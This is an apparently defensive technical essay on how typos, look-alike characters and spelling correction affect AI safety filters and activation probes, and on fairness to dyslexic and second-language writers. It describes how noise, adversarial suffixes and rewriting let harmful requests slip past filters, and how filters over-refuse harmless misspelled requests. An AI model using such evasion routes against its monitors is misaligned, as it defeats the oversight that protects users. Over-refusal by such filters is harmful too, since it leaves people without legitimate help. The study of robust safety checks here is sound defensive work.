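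Typing mistakes can cause a filter to flag harmless requests. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 1.6% of clean harmless requests, but 26.2% of harmless requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout, a common accident for people who switch between the Russian and Latin alphabets. Its developers had included both harmless and harmful examples of this error in the training data.

The best controlled evidence for English points to smaller effects. As a comparison for a study of dialect, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, added random typos to 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts for image generators. They tested five levels of noise, each with five random seeds. OpenAI's moderation service detected 30.0% of the harmful prompts without typos, and typos lowered that by 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points. Its false alarm rate stayed below 0.5%. Typos lowered the detection rate of LatentGuard,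 an open filter, by 1.4 to 3.6 points and raised its false alarm rate from 3.8% to between 6.3% and 8.9%.

Heavier or more deliberate changes reduce a filter's accuracy more, even when the filter is a large model. In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini detected 92% of toxic Chinese text in its original form and an average of 70% after character changes. The rate ranged from 49% to 92% depending on the kind of change, so an average over several kinds is a poor guide to the worst one. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) measured misses and false alarms in twelve models that moderated Chinese text with altered characters. Both rose, and accuracy fell by about 6 points.

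Larger versions of Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard missed fewer altered requests, though size is clearly not the only factor. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found a similar trend in small models that make quick decisions on tasks unrelated to safety. With typos in 20% of characters, a model with 0.8 billion parameters changed 16% of its decisions and one with 9 billion changed 6%. The smaller model changed at most 3% of its decisions about medical cases, where enough clues survived the typos, but 28% on one test of logical relations between sentences. By the same reasoning, typos should make a small filter more likely to miss a short harmful request with a single telling word than a long request with many.

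Training filters on altered text can also help. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) reports that this training improved detection of disguised toxic Korean and preserved performance on ordinary text. The text can also be corrected before it reaches the filter, but correction has its own risks.

### How a typo disturbs a probe

David and colleagues measured how much a typo changes the activations that a probe reads. The activation at each token is a vector, with a length and a direction. In three open models, a neighbouring-key typo rotated the vector at the mistyped token by an average of 43° to 56° and hardly changed its length. For comparison, the vectors at the ends of different messages were about 35° apart in Llama-3.1-8B.

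The researchers used typos that left the number of tokens in the word unchanged, so the turn did not come from the word splitting into more tokens. This part of the study did not measure the effect of typos that do split a word into more tokens, which could be different.

Turning a vector h of length R through an angle θ moves its tip by 2R sin(θ/2), which is 0.73R for 43° and 0.94R for 56°. A simple probe's raw score is w·h + b, so the turn can change the score by at most this distance times the length of the weight vector w. The actual change may be much smaller, because only movement along w affects the score.

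The disturbance falls below 15% of its original size within about 10 tokens after the typo. In Llama, a typo ten tokens before the end of the message turned the final activation by only 4.7°. Replacing the final question mark with a full stop turned it by 7.9°, and replacing it with a slash turned it by 26.4°.

A typo can make a probe fail without changing the model's answer. The model can use every token to work out what the user wants, so one misspelled word usually does little harm. Many probes read only the activation at the last token of the user's message, using weights learned from clean text, so an error just before that token can change the score a great deal.

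### What the probe missed

To measure the practical effect, David and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with messages from 29 public datasets. About a third of the 168,440 messages were malicious, including harmful requests, scams and attempts to override a system's instructions. They split the messages into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. For the noisy test, they added the light errors described earlier, an average of 3.3 edits per message. Several of these edits fell at or near the end of the message.

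At a 1% false alarm rate, the last-token probe detected 97.4% of the clean malicious messages and 85.4% of the noisy ones. Out of 1,000 malicious messages, it would miss 26 if they were clean and 146 if they were noisy.

This barely shows in a common summary measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Most harmful messages still scored higher than most harmless ones, but the result at a 1% false alarm limit depends on the small overlap between the two groups' scores.

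With a lower threshold, the probe would catch more of the noisy harmful messages but raise more false alarms. If the service accepted a 5% false alarm rate, the probe would miss 33 of the 1,000 noisy harmful messages instead of 146. It would also raise 5,000 false alarms for every 100,000 harmless messages instead of 1,000.

The researchers reset the threshold for the noisy messages so that the probe still flagged at most 1% of the harmless ones. A deployed probe would more likely keep a threshold chosen on clean text. Because noise also raised the scores of some harmless messages, the probe would then probably miss fewer than 146 harmful messages but flag more than 1% of the harmless ones. A tester should report both error rates at the threshold the service uses.

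### Three ways to repair a probe

The most direct repair is to have the probe read more of the message. David and colleagues compared five probes on the light errors and on a heavy version with a typo in every second word. The table gives the change in detection, in percentage points, at a 1% false alarm rate.

| What the probe reads | Light errors | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
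| Average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| All tokens, plain average | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| All tokens, learned weighting | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| All tokens, highest values | −0.5 | −3.9 |

All three probes that read the full message lost at most 0.5 points on the light errors, because a few disturbed tokens have little influence among many normal ones. When the errors were everywhere, a plain average included the damaged tokens with the same weight as the rest. The probes that could weight some tokens more heavily or pick out the highest values did better, but still lost almost 4 points, which means nearly 40 more misses per 1,000 harmful messages.

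The last-token probe lost more points from about three edits, several of them near the end of the message, than from typos throughout it. The position of errors can therefore matter more than their number, and a test that places typos at random may miss a probe's weakest point. A more complex probe did not help, as a small neural network reading the same token lost 12.5 points.

A developer who wants to keep a last-token probe can instead train it on noisy examples. David and colleagues added random combinations of typing, capitalisation and punctuation errors to the training messages. The retrained probe detected 97.5% of clean malicious messages and 93.8% of noisy ones, which narrowed the gap from 12.0 points to 3.7. With this method, the developer must guess which errors users will make, and noise still reduced detection for several kinds of error included in the training.

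The most effective repair for the last-token probe is to add a fixed, neutral text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and apply the probe at the end of that text. By then, most of the disturbance from a typo has faded. The system then discards the added text and generates its answer from the original message, so the user notices nothing.

After being retrained at the new position, the probe detected 99.3% of clean malicious messages and 98.7% of noisy ones. It would miss about 14 of 1,000 noisy malicious messages, compared with 62 for the probe trained on noisy examples and 146 for the original. Processing the extra text took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32. These results are for the light errors, so they don't show how well the method would handle typos in every second word.

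### Probes on unfamiliar messages

All of these detection rates come from messages that resemble the training data. David and colleagues also left one dataset out of training at a time and tested the probes on it, and the probes did much worse even without noise. On the seven datasets that contained both malicious and harmless messages, the last-token probe detected an average of 38.9% of clean malicious messages at a 1% false alarm rate. The best of the five original probes reached 46.3%, and the last-token probe with the added text reached 47.2%.

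Noise then lowered the last-token probe's average by only another 3.5 points, partly because on two datasets the probe detected less than 3% of the clean malicious messages and had almost no detections to lose. On the two where it had worked best, light errors cut detection from 93.5% to 85.4% and from 82.4% to 71.2%. These losses were similar to the one on familiar data, so the small average drop does not mean the probe had become more robust. Here too, detection still fell with the added text, by 4.5 points.

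The probe tests also used only one layer of a single model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers, who work for the security company Zenity, found similar disturbances from typos in two other models but did not test probes on them. Larger models may represent misspelled words differently, and probes in commercial products may be trained on far more varied data. A developer would need to repeat the test on its own probe, using both noisy text and messages from at least one source not in the training data.

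## Deciding whether to correct spelling before the safety check

If misspellings make a filter less accurate, a developer can try correcting the spelling in each message before it reaches the filter. This can reveal a harmful request that the filter would otherwise miss, but a wrong correction can make a harmless question look harmful or a harmful request look harmless. The result depends on what the system corrects and on whether the filter, the model or both receive the corrected text.

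### Characters, words or the whole message

The mildest option is normalization, which applies fixed rules to characters, case and spacing. The rules might replace a Cyrillic "a" with the Latin one, delete invisible characters and reduce several spaces to one. Normalization doesn't involve guessing which word the writer meant, so it leaves "definately" unchanged.

A spelling corrector guesses which word the writer intended and substitutes it. This can repair both typing slips and spelling errors. A wrong guess produces a miscorrection, a correction that changes what the writer meant.

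A developer can also have a language model rewrite the whole message. The model can handle several errors, slang and poor grammar at once, but it may drop details, soften the tone or state a request more clearly than the writer did.

According to Sperduti and Moreo, many industrial systems clean up text before processing it, but this does not solve the problem of misspellings. One reason is that there is often no single standard to correct to. "Labor" is correct in American English and "labour" in British English, and a system should treat them alike. Correction can also erase features of dialect that carry meaning.

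### How a spelling corrector picks a word

A classic method, the noisy-channel model, picks the candidate word c with the highest value of

P(c | context) × P(typed word | c)

The first factor is the probability that c would appear in that place in the sentence. The second is the probability that someone who meant c would type what the user typed. By Bayes' rule, their product is proportional to the probability that the user meant c, if the chance of each misspelling depends only on the intended word.

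Suppose a parent types "how do I kill lise in my daughter's hair". The intended word could be "lice", "lies" or the name "Lise". Suppose also that people who mean "lice" type "lise" 1% of the time, because the two would sound alike. People who mean "lies" type it 2% of the time, by swapping the last two letters, and people who mean "Lise" leave out the capital 30% of the time.

The table compares three correctors that use different amounts of context. Each cell shows the probability of the word in context, in parts per million, multiplied by the probability of the misspelling. All the numbers are invented.

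| Context used | lice | lies | Lise | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only how common each word is | 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 | 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | lies |
| The previous word, "kill" | 200 × 0.01 = 2 | 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 | 30 × 0.3 = 9 | Lise |
| The whole sentence | 600,000 × 0.01 = 6,000 | 100 × 0.02 = 2 | 500 × 0.3 = 150 | lice |

If the filter receives "lice", the message is an ordinary question about pests, and the filter lets it through. With "lies", the sentence makes little sense, but the filter would probably still pass it. With "Lise", the message looks like a plan to kill someone, and the filter may well block it, even though the parent's question was harmless.

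A developer can reduce such mistakes by having the corrector change a word only when the replacement's probability is above a threshold, such as 95%. If these are the only three candidates, the corrector that uses the whole sentence gives "lice" a probability of 97.5% (6,000/6,152). The other two give their choices 85% and 79%, so they would both leave "lise" unchanged.

Context can't help if the right word is missing from the corrector's vocabulary. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robots that follow written commands, describes how a corrector could change "put the pan on the tray" to "put the pen on the tray" because its vocabulary included "pen" but not "pan". In a safety check, a corrector with no names in its vocabulary could hide a threat by turning a question about killing Lise into one about killing lice.

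### Where to use the corrected text

The system can use the corrected text in four ways:

1. It can replace the original, so that both the filter and the model read only the corrected version.
2. It can give the corrected copy to the filter and the original to the model.
3. It can have the filter score both versions and act on the stricter verdict.
4. It can ask the user to confirm the correction before going on.

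The table shows what would happen to the parent's question, assuming the filter passes the original spelling and the model can understand it.

| Use of the corrected text | Corrector picks "lice" | Corrector picks "lies" | Corrector picks "Lise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the original | Answered | Misunderstood | Blocked |
| Goes to the filter only | Answered | Answered | Blocked |
| Filter scores both versions | Answered | Answered | Blocked |
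| User confirms first | Answered | User fixes it | User fixes it |

Replacing the original text with a corrected version passes every miscorrection to the model, often for little benefit. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) found that language models repair much character noise internally. A small filter is more likely to need the correction, so it makes sense to give the filter a corrected copy and the model the original.

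A filter that reads only the spell-corrected copy of a message can miss a harmful request that it would have caught in the original. Scoring both versions and blocking the message if either score exceeds the threshold prevents this. Suppose a filter misses 20% of misspelled harmful messages as typed and 12% after correction. With both checks, it misses at most 12%, because a message has to pass both to get through.

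Checking both the typed and corrected versions of a message also causes more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 3% of harmless messages as typed and 2% after correction, the combined rate is between 3% and 5%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Some of the improvement in detection may therefore come from flagging more messages. For a fair comparison, the tester should raise the threshold until the combined false alarm rate is back to 3%, and check whether the filter still misses fewer harmful messages than it did without correction.

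Asking the user is the most reliable way to find out what a harmless writer meant, but asking about every typo would be tiresome. It makes most sense when two plausible corrections lead to different verdicts, as "lice" and "Lise" do. The model should then receive the confirmed text, so that a malicious user who falsely confirms "lice" would get only advice about lice. If the model received the original text instead, a false confirmation would be an easy way around the filter.

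### Normalizing characters

Look-alike letters from other alphabets need their own conversion rules. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), such letters fooled a detector of AI-written text 41% of the time. The most thorough standard conversion left that rate at 41%, but a table that maps each look-alike to its Latin counterpart cut it to 2%.

A longer mapping table can work worse than a shorter one. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) compared two tables on nine detectors of AI-written text. Unicode's full list of confusable characters reversed 98.0% of the substitutions, while a shorter, hand-picked table reversed 61.8%. But the full list also rewrote 15% of unaltered documents in one collection, compared with 3% for the short table. The full list did not restore detection, and it made four of the nine detectors wrongly flag more human writing as AI-written.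 The short table did not increase false positives, and in a test that changed only characters, it restored detection to between 86% and 104% of its original level.

In that study, replacing each run of spaces with a single space also restored at least 90% of the original detection on all nine detectors. These detectors judge who wrote a text rather than whether it is harmful, so the benefit may differ for a safety filter. The damage to unaltered documents is a concern for any system that uses the full list.

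Some rules that are safe for English can cause errors in other languages. One rule in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another detector of AI-written text, removes accent marks. In Spanish, this would turn "año" (year) into "ano" (anus), which could trip a filter for sexual content. A look-alike table can also damage Russian text by swapping some Cyrillic letters for Latin ones. Applying the table only to words that mix alphabets would avoid most of that damage.

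Fixed rules have also helped a safety filter. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) describes a small Polish filter that detects hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Altering the text changed 8.7% of the filter's labels, but only 3.0% changed when fixed rules undid common disguises before the text reached the filter. The rules also raised its average F1 score across the five categories by 6.9 percentage points on altered text. The developers had already trained the filter on typos, leetspeak and look-alike characters, so normalization seems to help even after such training. Neither figure separates the harmful messages the filter missed from the harmless ones it flagged.

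Normalising text can make attacks more likely to succeed when the model reads the cleaned version. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the success rate per attempt rose from 11.3% to 15.0% after they standardised characters, case and spacing. The share of harmful requests that the model eventually answered stayed at 89%.

This is probably because noise can make a request harder to understand as well as harder to refuse. If the model understands 60% of noisy requests and refuses 80% of those, it complies with 12% of all noisy requests (0.6 × 0.2). If cleaning the text raises understanding to 80% and leaves the refusal rate unchanged, compliance rises to 16% (0.8 × 0.2). Cleaning reduces compliance only if it raises the refusal rate enough to outweigh the gain in understanding.

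### Correcting words

The best-known evidence for spelling correction comes from a classifier that predates modern chatbots. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) tested a version of BERT that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. It was right about 90.3% of unaltered reviews. When the researchers searched each review for a one-letter change that would make the classifier wrong, its accuracy fell to 45.8%. Putting a word recogniser in front of the classifier raised accuracy under this attack to 75.0%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by 2 points.

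The recogniser represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and the letters in between, ignoring their order, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation. It uses the surrounding words to predict the intended one. When the only errors were swapped letters, it restored accuracy to 88.3%, the same accuracy it gave on unaltered reviews.

This test favoured the recogniser because the alterations never changed the first or last letter of a word, and the recogniser had trained on the same kinds of error. However, the researchers used the most damaging typos they could find. Ordinary typos would have harmed the classifier less, leaving less for the recogniser to restore.

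The most accurate recogniser got 6.9 words in 100 wrong and restored the classifier's accuracy to 73.0%. The best defence was a version that got 10.6 words in 100 wrong but restored accuracy to 75.0%. It replaced every word it could not identify with "a", so different misspellings of a rare word all led to the same result and an attacker had fewer ways to influence the classifier.

Replacing unfamiliar words with "a" would be risky in a safety filter. An unfamiliar word rarely determines whether a film review is positive, but in a harmful request it could be the name of a poison, and replacing it would remove the main evidence of harm. In Pruthi and colleagues' tests, this version altered some correctly spelled names. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89.0% to 84.0% in a task that involved comparing the meaning of two sentences.

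A simple corrector can repair most damaged words without helping the model. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested one that, like the corrector that chose "lies" in the example, ignored context. It replaced each suspicious word with the most common known word within two edits. This restored 67.0% of the damaged words but did not significantly improve accuracy in any of eight combinations of model and task, and it made accuracy significantly worse in one.

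Partial repair explains some of this. If a corrector has a 67% chance of restoring each word, independently of the others, it fully restores a sentence with five damaged words only about 14% of the time (0.67⁵). The method's detector also had a false-repair rate of 22% to 25%, so the corrector changed some correct words. A filter might benefit more than a model solving a reasoning problem, because restoring one key word can be enough to reveal a harmful request.

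*Phonemizing User-Generated Text* (2026) tested OpenAI's moderation model on 18,373 sentences of informal English, Korean and Vietnamese, first as people had written them and then in standard spelling. The verdict changed for 385 sentences (2.1%), and the share flagged rose from 7.0% to 7.6%.

Those figures imply that the filter flagged about 250 sentences only in the standard version and about 135 only as written. A filter that read only the standard version would therefore have passed those 135. The study did not check which verdicts were right, so the new flags could be correct detections or false alarms. The small overall change suggests that a large modern filter already handles most informal spelling, at least in text where few people are trying to evade it.

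Correction can reduce false alarms when a filter learns it as part of its task. *ReCAST* (2026) trained a filter for Chinese text messages to restore disguised text as well as label it. Of 250 harmless messages, the filter wrongly flagged 7 (2.8%) as fraud, gambling or pornography, compared with 40 (16.0%) for another classification method. The difference reflects the whole training method, so restoring the text may account for only part of it.

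### Rewriting the whole message

Researchers first tested rewriting on chat models as a defence against adversarial suffixes, not misspellings. An adversarial suffix is a string of apparent gibberish that a program has optimised to make a model comply with the request before it. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT paraphrased each request before it reached another model. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

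| Model | No suffix | With suffix | With suffix, then paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Paraphrasing worked mainly because ChatGPT left out the gibberish suffix. It made Vicuna and Guanaco only about as safe as they were without a suffix. Alpaca's improvement came partly from ChatGPT returning a refusal message instead of a paraphrase for some harmful requests. A misspelled request contains no separate string to leave out, so these results are weak evidence on whether rewriting protects against misspelling.

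Paraphrasing also made the models less useful, lowering quality scores for their answers to ordinary instructions by about 10% to 15%. Occasionally, ChatGPT answered the instruction instead of rewording it, and the other model received that answer as its input. Vicuna would then thank the user for the information.

Newer evidence shows that rewriting can weaken refusal even when the original request has no errors. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested eleven defences on six open models. In one defence, the model rewrites the request before answering it. Another, called retokenization, splits words into smaller tokens than usual without changing their spelling. The table gives the share of harmful XSTest requests that each model failed to refuse.

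| Model | No defence | Rewriting | Retokenization |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% | 24.1% | 33.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.1% | 21.0% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% | 31.5% | 16.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.0% | 31.2% | 25.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 31.5% | 30.2% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.0% | 19.1% | 18.5% |

Rewriting raised the rate on five of the six models, and the average rose from 18.5% to 26.2%. The changes for Mistral, Phi and Qwen are small enough to be chance, but the change for Llama is not. With rewriting, the models also refused few harmless requests, often fewer than with any other defence. Together, these results suggest that rewriting made the models more permissive in general.

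In a different kind of test, refusals also fell after rewriting. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) examined defences against malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads during a task. Without a defence, a Llama model failed 45 tasks, 39 of them by refusing. With paraphrasing, it failed 23 tasks, none by refusing.

Rewriting a request may make a model less likely to refuse it in the same way that technical terms do, by removing alarming words or making the request sound more professional. It may also turn a harmful request into a harmless one, which the model then rightly answers. Zhang and colleagues counted requests that the models failed to refuse, so some of the increase may come from answers that gave no real help with the original request.

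Retokenization is a particularly poor choice for misspelled text. Jain and colleagues introduced it to break up the exact token sequences that adversarial suffixes rely on. When they applied it to harmful requests without a suffix, Vicuna's compliance rose from 6% to 11% and Guanaco's from 31% to 33%, while Falcon's fell from 78% to 73%. They suggested that models learn to refuse requests split into the usual tokens, and do so less reliably when the splits change. Misspellings already change the splits, and retokenization would disrupt them further.

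Vega and colleagues suggested paraphrasing, retokenization and a typo corrector like the one from 2019 as low-compute defences against random character edits. They did not test any of these.

### Training on noise or taking a vote

Instead of correcting the text, a developer can train the filter or model on noisy examples. Pruthi and colleagues found that this gave little protection against the most damaging typos. Further training on randomly misspelled reviews left the classifier at 41.0% accuracy, slightly worse than with no defence. Training on typos that had fooled it raised accuracy only to 47.0%, far below the 75.0% it reached with the word recogniser. The classifier learned the misspellings in its training examples but did not generalise to new ones.

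Noise training has worked better against ordinary errors. It recovered most of the detection that David and colleagues' last-token probe had lost to light typos. A developer can also combine noise training with normalization, but the result depends on when the text is normalized. *DeBERTa-ConPara* reports that normalizing text at the time of use was an effective defence, while normalizing the training data removed the altered examples that the detector needed to learn from. Its final detector therefore trains on raw text and normalizes only the text it has to judge.

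Training on noise can also teach a model to refuse requests because they contain noise. Vega and colleagues added random strings to 80 harmless questions and gave them to the version of Zephyr trained against adversarial suffixes. Refusals rose with the length of the string and levelled off at about 25 characters, close to the length of the suffixes used in training. Many of the refusals used the exact sentence the model had learned to give when attacked. Shorter strings caused fewer wrong refusals, but the protection against harmful requests was also weaker.

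Vega and colleagues suggest adding harmless requests with the same kind of noise to the training data, so that the noise no longer predicts the right response. This is sensible but may not be enough, because HiveTraceGuard-Pro was trained this way and still flagged about a quarter of the harmless requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes SmoothLLM, which makes several copies of a message and randomly changes some characters in each instead of correcting the spelling. It then sends every copy to the model and follows the majority of the results. Its designers built it to defend against adversarial suffixes, which often stop working when a few characters change. A plainly worded harmful request doesn't depend on exact characters in this way, and random edits can even lead the model to answer it.

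Voting makes the model's usual response more likely. If the model has a 20% chance of answering each altered copy of a harmful request, independently of the others, the chance that it answers at least three of five copies is about 6%. If it has a 60% chance of answering each copy, that figure rises to 68%. Voting can therefore protect against an occasional lapse, but it makes a harmful answer more likely for requests that the model usually answers when they contain noise.

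In Zhang and colleagues' test on correctly spelled requests, SmoothLLM lowered the share of harmful requests that went unrefused on all six models, but by no more than 4 points. It was also one of the defences that needed the most computation, because the model has to process every altered copy of a request. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) proposes a successor that repairs the copies before the model processes them. The repair could reduce the damage that the added noise does to harmless requests, but it could also introduce miscorrections.

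### When correction is worth adding

Perfect spelling correction can recover at most the difference between a filter's miss rates on noisy and clean messages, so a developer should measure that difference first. In the test by Kim and colleagues, random typos lowered the detection rate of OpenAI's moderation service by at most 2.8 points, so a corrector could have recovered no more than that. Correction could help much more with a filter that loses 10 or 20 points.

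The benefit also has to outweigh the damage to correctly spelled messages, which are usually far more numerous. Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages, 1,000 of them harmful, and 100 of the harmful ones contain misspellings. If correction lowers the miss rate on those 100 from 20% to 12%, the filter catches 8 more. If the corrector wrongly changes a word in 1% of the 99,000 harmless messages, and 2% of those changes trigger the filter, about 20 more harmless messages get blocked. If it wrongly changes 15% of the harmless messages, the number rises to about 300.

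For most systems, the evidence supports applying a short, tested set of character rules to the filter's copy of the message. The rules require almost no computation and rarely change ordinary text. They are less useful if the filter already handles look-alike characters correctly.

The case for spelling correction is weaker. It is worth trying when the developer can't retrain the filter and the filter misses many misspelled messages that the model understands. The corrector should use the whole sentence, recognize names and the vocabulary of harmful topics, and leave a word unchanged when the correction is uncertain. The filter should score the original message as well as the corrected one. Rewriting the message that the model reads is hard to justify as a defence against misspelling, since it weakened refusal in several models.

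To find out whether correction works, a tester needs harmful and harmless messages, each in a clean and a noisy version, and should run all four sets with and without correction. Several results would show that it is failing:

- **The filter misses more clean harmful messages.** The corrector is probably replacing harmful terms that it doesn't know with harmless ones.
- **The filter flags more harmless messages.** Reading the messages whose verdict changed will show whether miscorrections such as "Lise" are responsible.
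- **The filter catches no more noisy harmful messages at the same false alarm rate.** Any apparent gain came from flagging more messages of every kind.
- **The model complies with more of the harmful requests that reach it.** If the model reads the corrected text, the correction may be making those requests easier to understand.
- **Success over many tries stays the same while success on a single try falls.** The estimate from stored answers will show whether a persistent sender still gets through.
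- **Errors rise for some writers while the average improves.** The tester needs separate error rates for different groups of writers to see this.

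## Checking the effect on non-native and dyslexic writers

A spelling corrector can lower a filter's average error rate and still make the filter work less well for the people who misspell most. Many of those people have dyslexia (a lifelong difficulty with reading, spelling or writing) or are writing in a second language. Their misspellings often differ from typing slips, so a test that uses only typing slips may not show that the system fails on their writing.

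### How their errors differ from typing slips

Early research on typing errors found that over 80% consisted of a single wrong, missing or extra letter, or two letters swapped. In *Computer Correction of Real-word Spelling Errors in Dyslexic Text*, Pedler (2007) found that only 53% of 577 distinct errors were of this kind. Another 39% differed from the intended word by more than one letter, and 8% had a missing or extra space. The errors came from homework by Pedler's dyslexic daughter, stories by secondary school pupils in the 1960s, and one person's office documents. Not all of the writers had been diagnosed with dyslexia, although Pedler thought that many of the pupils would count as dyslexic today.

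Some of these misspellings follow the word's sound, such as "futcher" for "future". Others leave out a repeated syllable, such as "rembers" for "remembers". About 17% were real-word errors, such as "stare" for "start" or "fowling" for "following". *A Spellchecker for Dyslexia*, a study of Spanish text by people with dyslexia, put the share at nearly 20% and found that commercial spell checkers detected these errors least often. *A Computer-Based Method to Improve the Spelling of Children with Dyslexia* drew on 2,654 English and 1,171 Spanish errors. It lists wrong letters, misplaced spaces and morphological errors, which affect meaningful parts of words such as endings.

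People writing in a second language also carry over sounds and spellings from their first. A French speaker may write "adress" because the French word has one "d". Hammarberg and Grigonytė found that pronunciation explained a significant portion of the misspellings by non-native writers of Swedish, and that these errors caused problems for a spell checker. *Language Learners and Generic Spell Checkers in CALL* analysed 374 errors by 34 learners of German. It classified each error by the influence of another language, and separately by whether the learner lacked the knowledge to avoid it or had slipped.

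Most learner errors are still small. *A Benchmark Corpus of English Misspellings* (Flor, Fried and Rozovskaya, 2019) presents TOEFL-Spell, a collection of 6,121 errors from 883 essays written for an English proficiency test. About 83% were one character away from the correct word, 13% were two away and 5% were further. The collection excludes real-word errors. It also excludes low-scoring essays because they are hard to understand, so it provides little evidence about the learners who struggle most.

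Flor, Futagi and colleagues (2015), in *Patterns of misspellings in L2 and L1 English*, counted 26,412 misspellings in 3,000 essays by native and non-native writers, including low-scoring essays. They found that the severity of the errors depended on how well a person wrote, not on whether English was their first language. A tester who compares only native with non-native writers would therefore mix fluent and struggling writers in both groups.

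| Collection | Writers | Misspelled words | Real-word errors, as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedler's samples | Dyslexic or probably dyslexic | about 20% | 17% |
| 2015 essays | Native and non-native test takers | 2.7% | 18% |
| TOEFL-Spell | Learners with medium or high scores | 2.1% | excluded |

The two shares of real-word errors are similar, but errors overall are about seven times as frequent in one collection as in the other. Pedler chose passages to represent dyslexic misspelling, so 20% is probably too high for dyslexic writers in general. The annotators of the 2015 essays had not yet searched thoroughly for real-word errors, so 18% is probably too low. Even so, a checker that only looks words up in a dictionary would miss about one error in six in both collections.

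Names missing from a corrector's dictionary are another problem, especially for people who write about places and relatives outside the English-speaking world. But adding names can hide misspellings. The dictionary for the 2015 essays included the surname "Hince", so "hince" for "hence" became a real-word error, which a simple lookup would accept.

### How accurately correctors handle them

Older spell checkers did much worse on the errors typical of dyslexic writers. Pedler ran four commercial programs, including one designed for dyslexic users, on the 577 errors. The ranges in the table run from the worst program to the best.

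| Kind of error | Number | Intended word suggested | Flagged, but intended word not suggested | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One letter, or two swapped | 307 | 73–79% | 2–4% | 19–23% |
| More than one letter | 223 | 27–37% | 46–57% | 17–19% |
| Missing space | 19 | 0–58% | 42–100% | 0% |
| Extra space | 28 | 0% | 39–50% | 50–61% |
| All errors | 577 | 49–55% | 24–28% | 19–20% |

These figures overstate how well the programs would correct text automatically. Pedler counted an error as corrected if the intended word appeared anywhere in the list of suggestions, but a corrector that runs before a safety filter has to pick one word. For "musirls", meaning "muscles", two programs suggested "mussels" and none suggested the right word.

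Researchers later tried to catch real-word errors with confusion sets, which are small groups of words that people mix up, such as "loose" and "lose". When the checker finds one member of a set, it tests whether another would fit the sentence better. It can only correct confusions that someone has listed. Pedler and Mitton, in *A Large List of Confusion Sets for Spellchecking*, assessed this method on a collection of real-word errors that people had made.

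Learners had similar trouble with spell checkers designed for native writers. The 2015 study's evidence for this includes *Evaluating automatic detection of misspellings in German* (Rimrott and Heift, 2008), which tested one such checker on learners' misspellings. The study also cites a newer corrector that used the context of each word and did almost equally well for native and non-native writers. That corrector was more accurate on essays with higher scores, which again suggests that proficiency matters more than first language.

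On TOEFL-Spell, the best corrector chose the right word for 88.1% of the errors. Without context, it was right for only 77.9%, and changed "fance" in a list of countries to "fence" instead of "France". About 30% of its mistakes with context were mild, in that it chose a close relative of the right word, such as "elastic" for "elasticity", or an equivalent, such as "don't" for "do not". It chose a more distant word for roughly 8% of all errors.

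Context helps the corrector less when the neighbouring words are also misspelled. One of its most useful clues came from the four words on each side of the error. If 2% of words are misspelled, independently of each other, all eight neighbours are correct 85% of the time, but if 20% are misspelled, this falls to 17%.

A spelling corrector that is equally accurate on everyone's misspellings would still make more wrong replacements for people who misspell more often. Suppose it replaces 12% of misspellings with the wrong word. In 20-word messages, someone who misspells 2% of words would get about one wrong replacement every 20 messages, while someone who misspells 20% would get about one every two messages.

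All of these tools predate today's language models, which can use the whole message and much more knowledge of the world. A current model would probably recognise "musirls" in a story about a cat getting ready to spring. Sperduti and Moreo report that new methods for handling misspellings have become scarce since large language models arrived, and they attribute this to the likely cost of experiments. The older figures help in choosing which errors to test, but they don't measure how much of the accuracy gap remains in a corrector from 2025 or 2026.

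A tester should measure that gap on newly collected text. TOEFL-Spell has been public since 2019, so a language model may have been trained on its essays and corrections and could score better on them than on new messages. The tester should also check whether the model changed correctly spelled words, because its replacements may read so smoothly that nobody notices them.

### Three kinds of harm

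Suppose someone spells by sound and types "how do I make a bom for dry skin". They mean "balm", which sounds much like "bomb" in some accents. The misspelling is one letter away from "bomb" and two away from "balm", so a corrector that relies mainly on letters would choose "bomb".

**The system wrongly refuses the message as typed.** Even without a spelling corrector, a filter might treat "make a bom" as a request for a weapon. Some errors that trigger filters are more common among certain writers. For example, text typed in the wrong keyboard layout often triggered HiveTraceGuard-Pro, and this mistake mostly affects people who use two alphabets.

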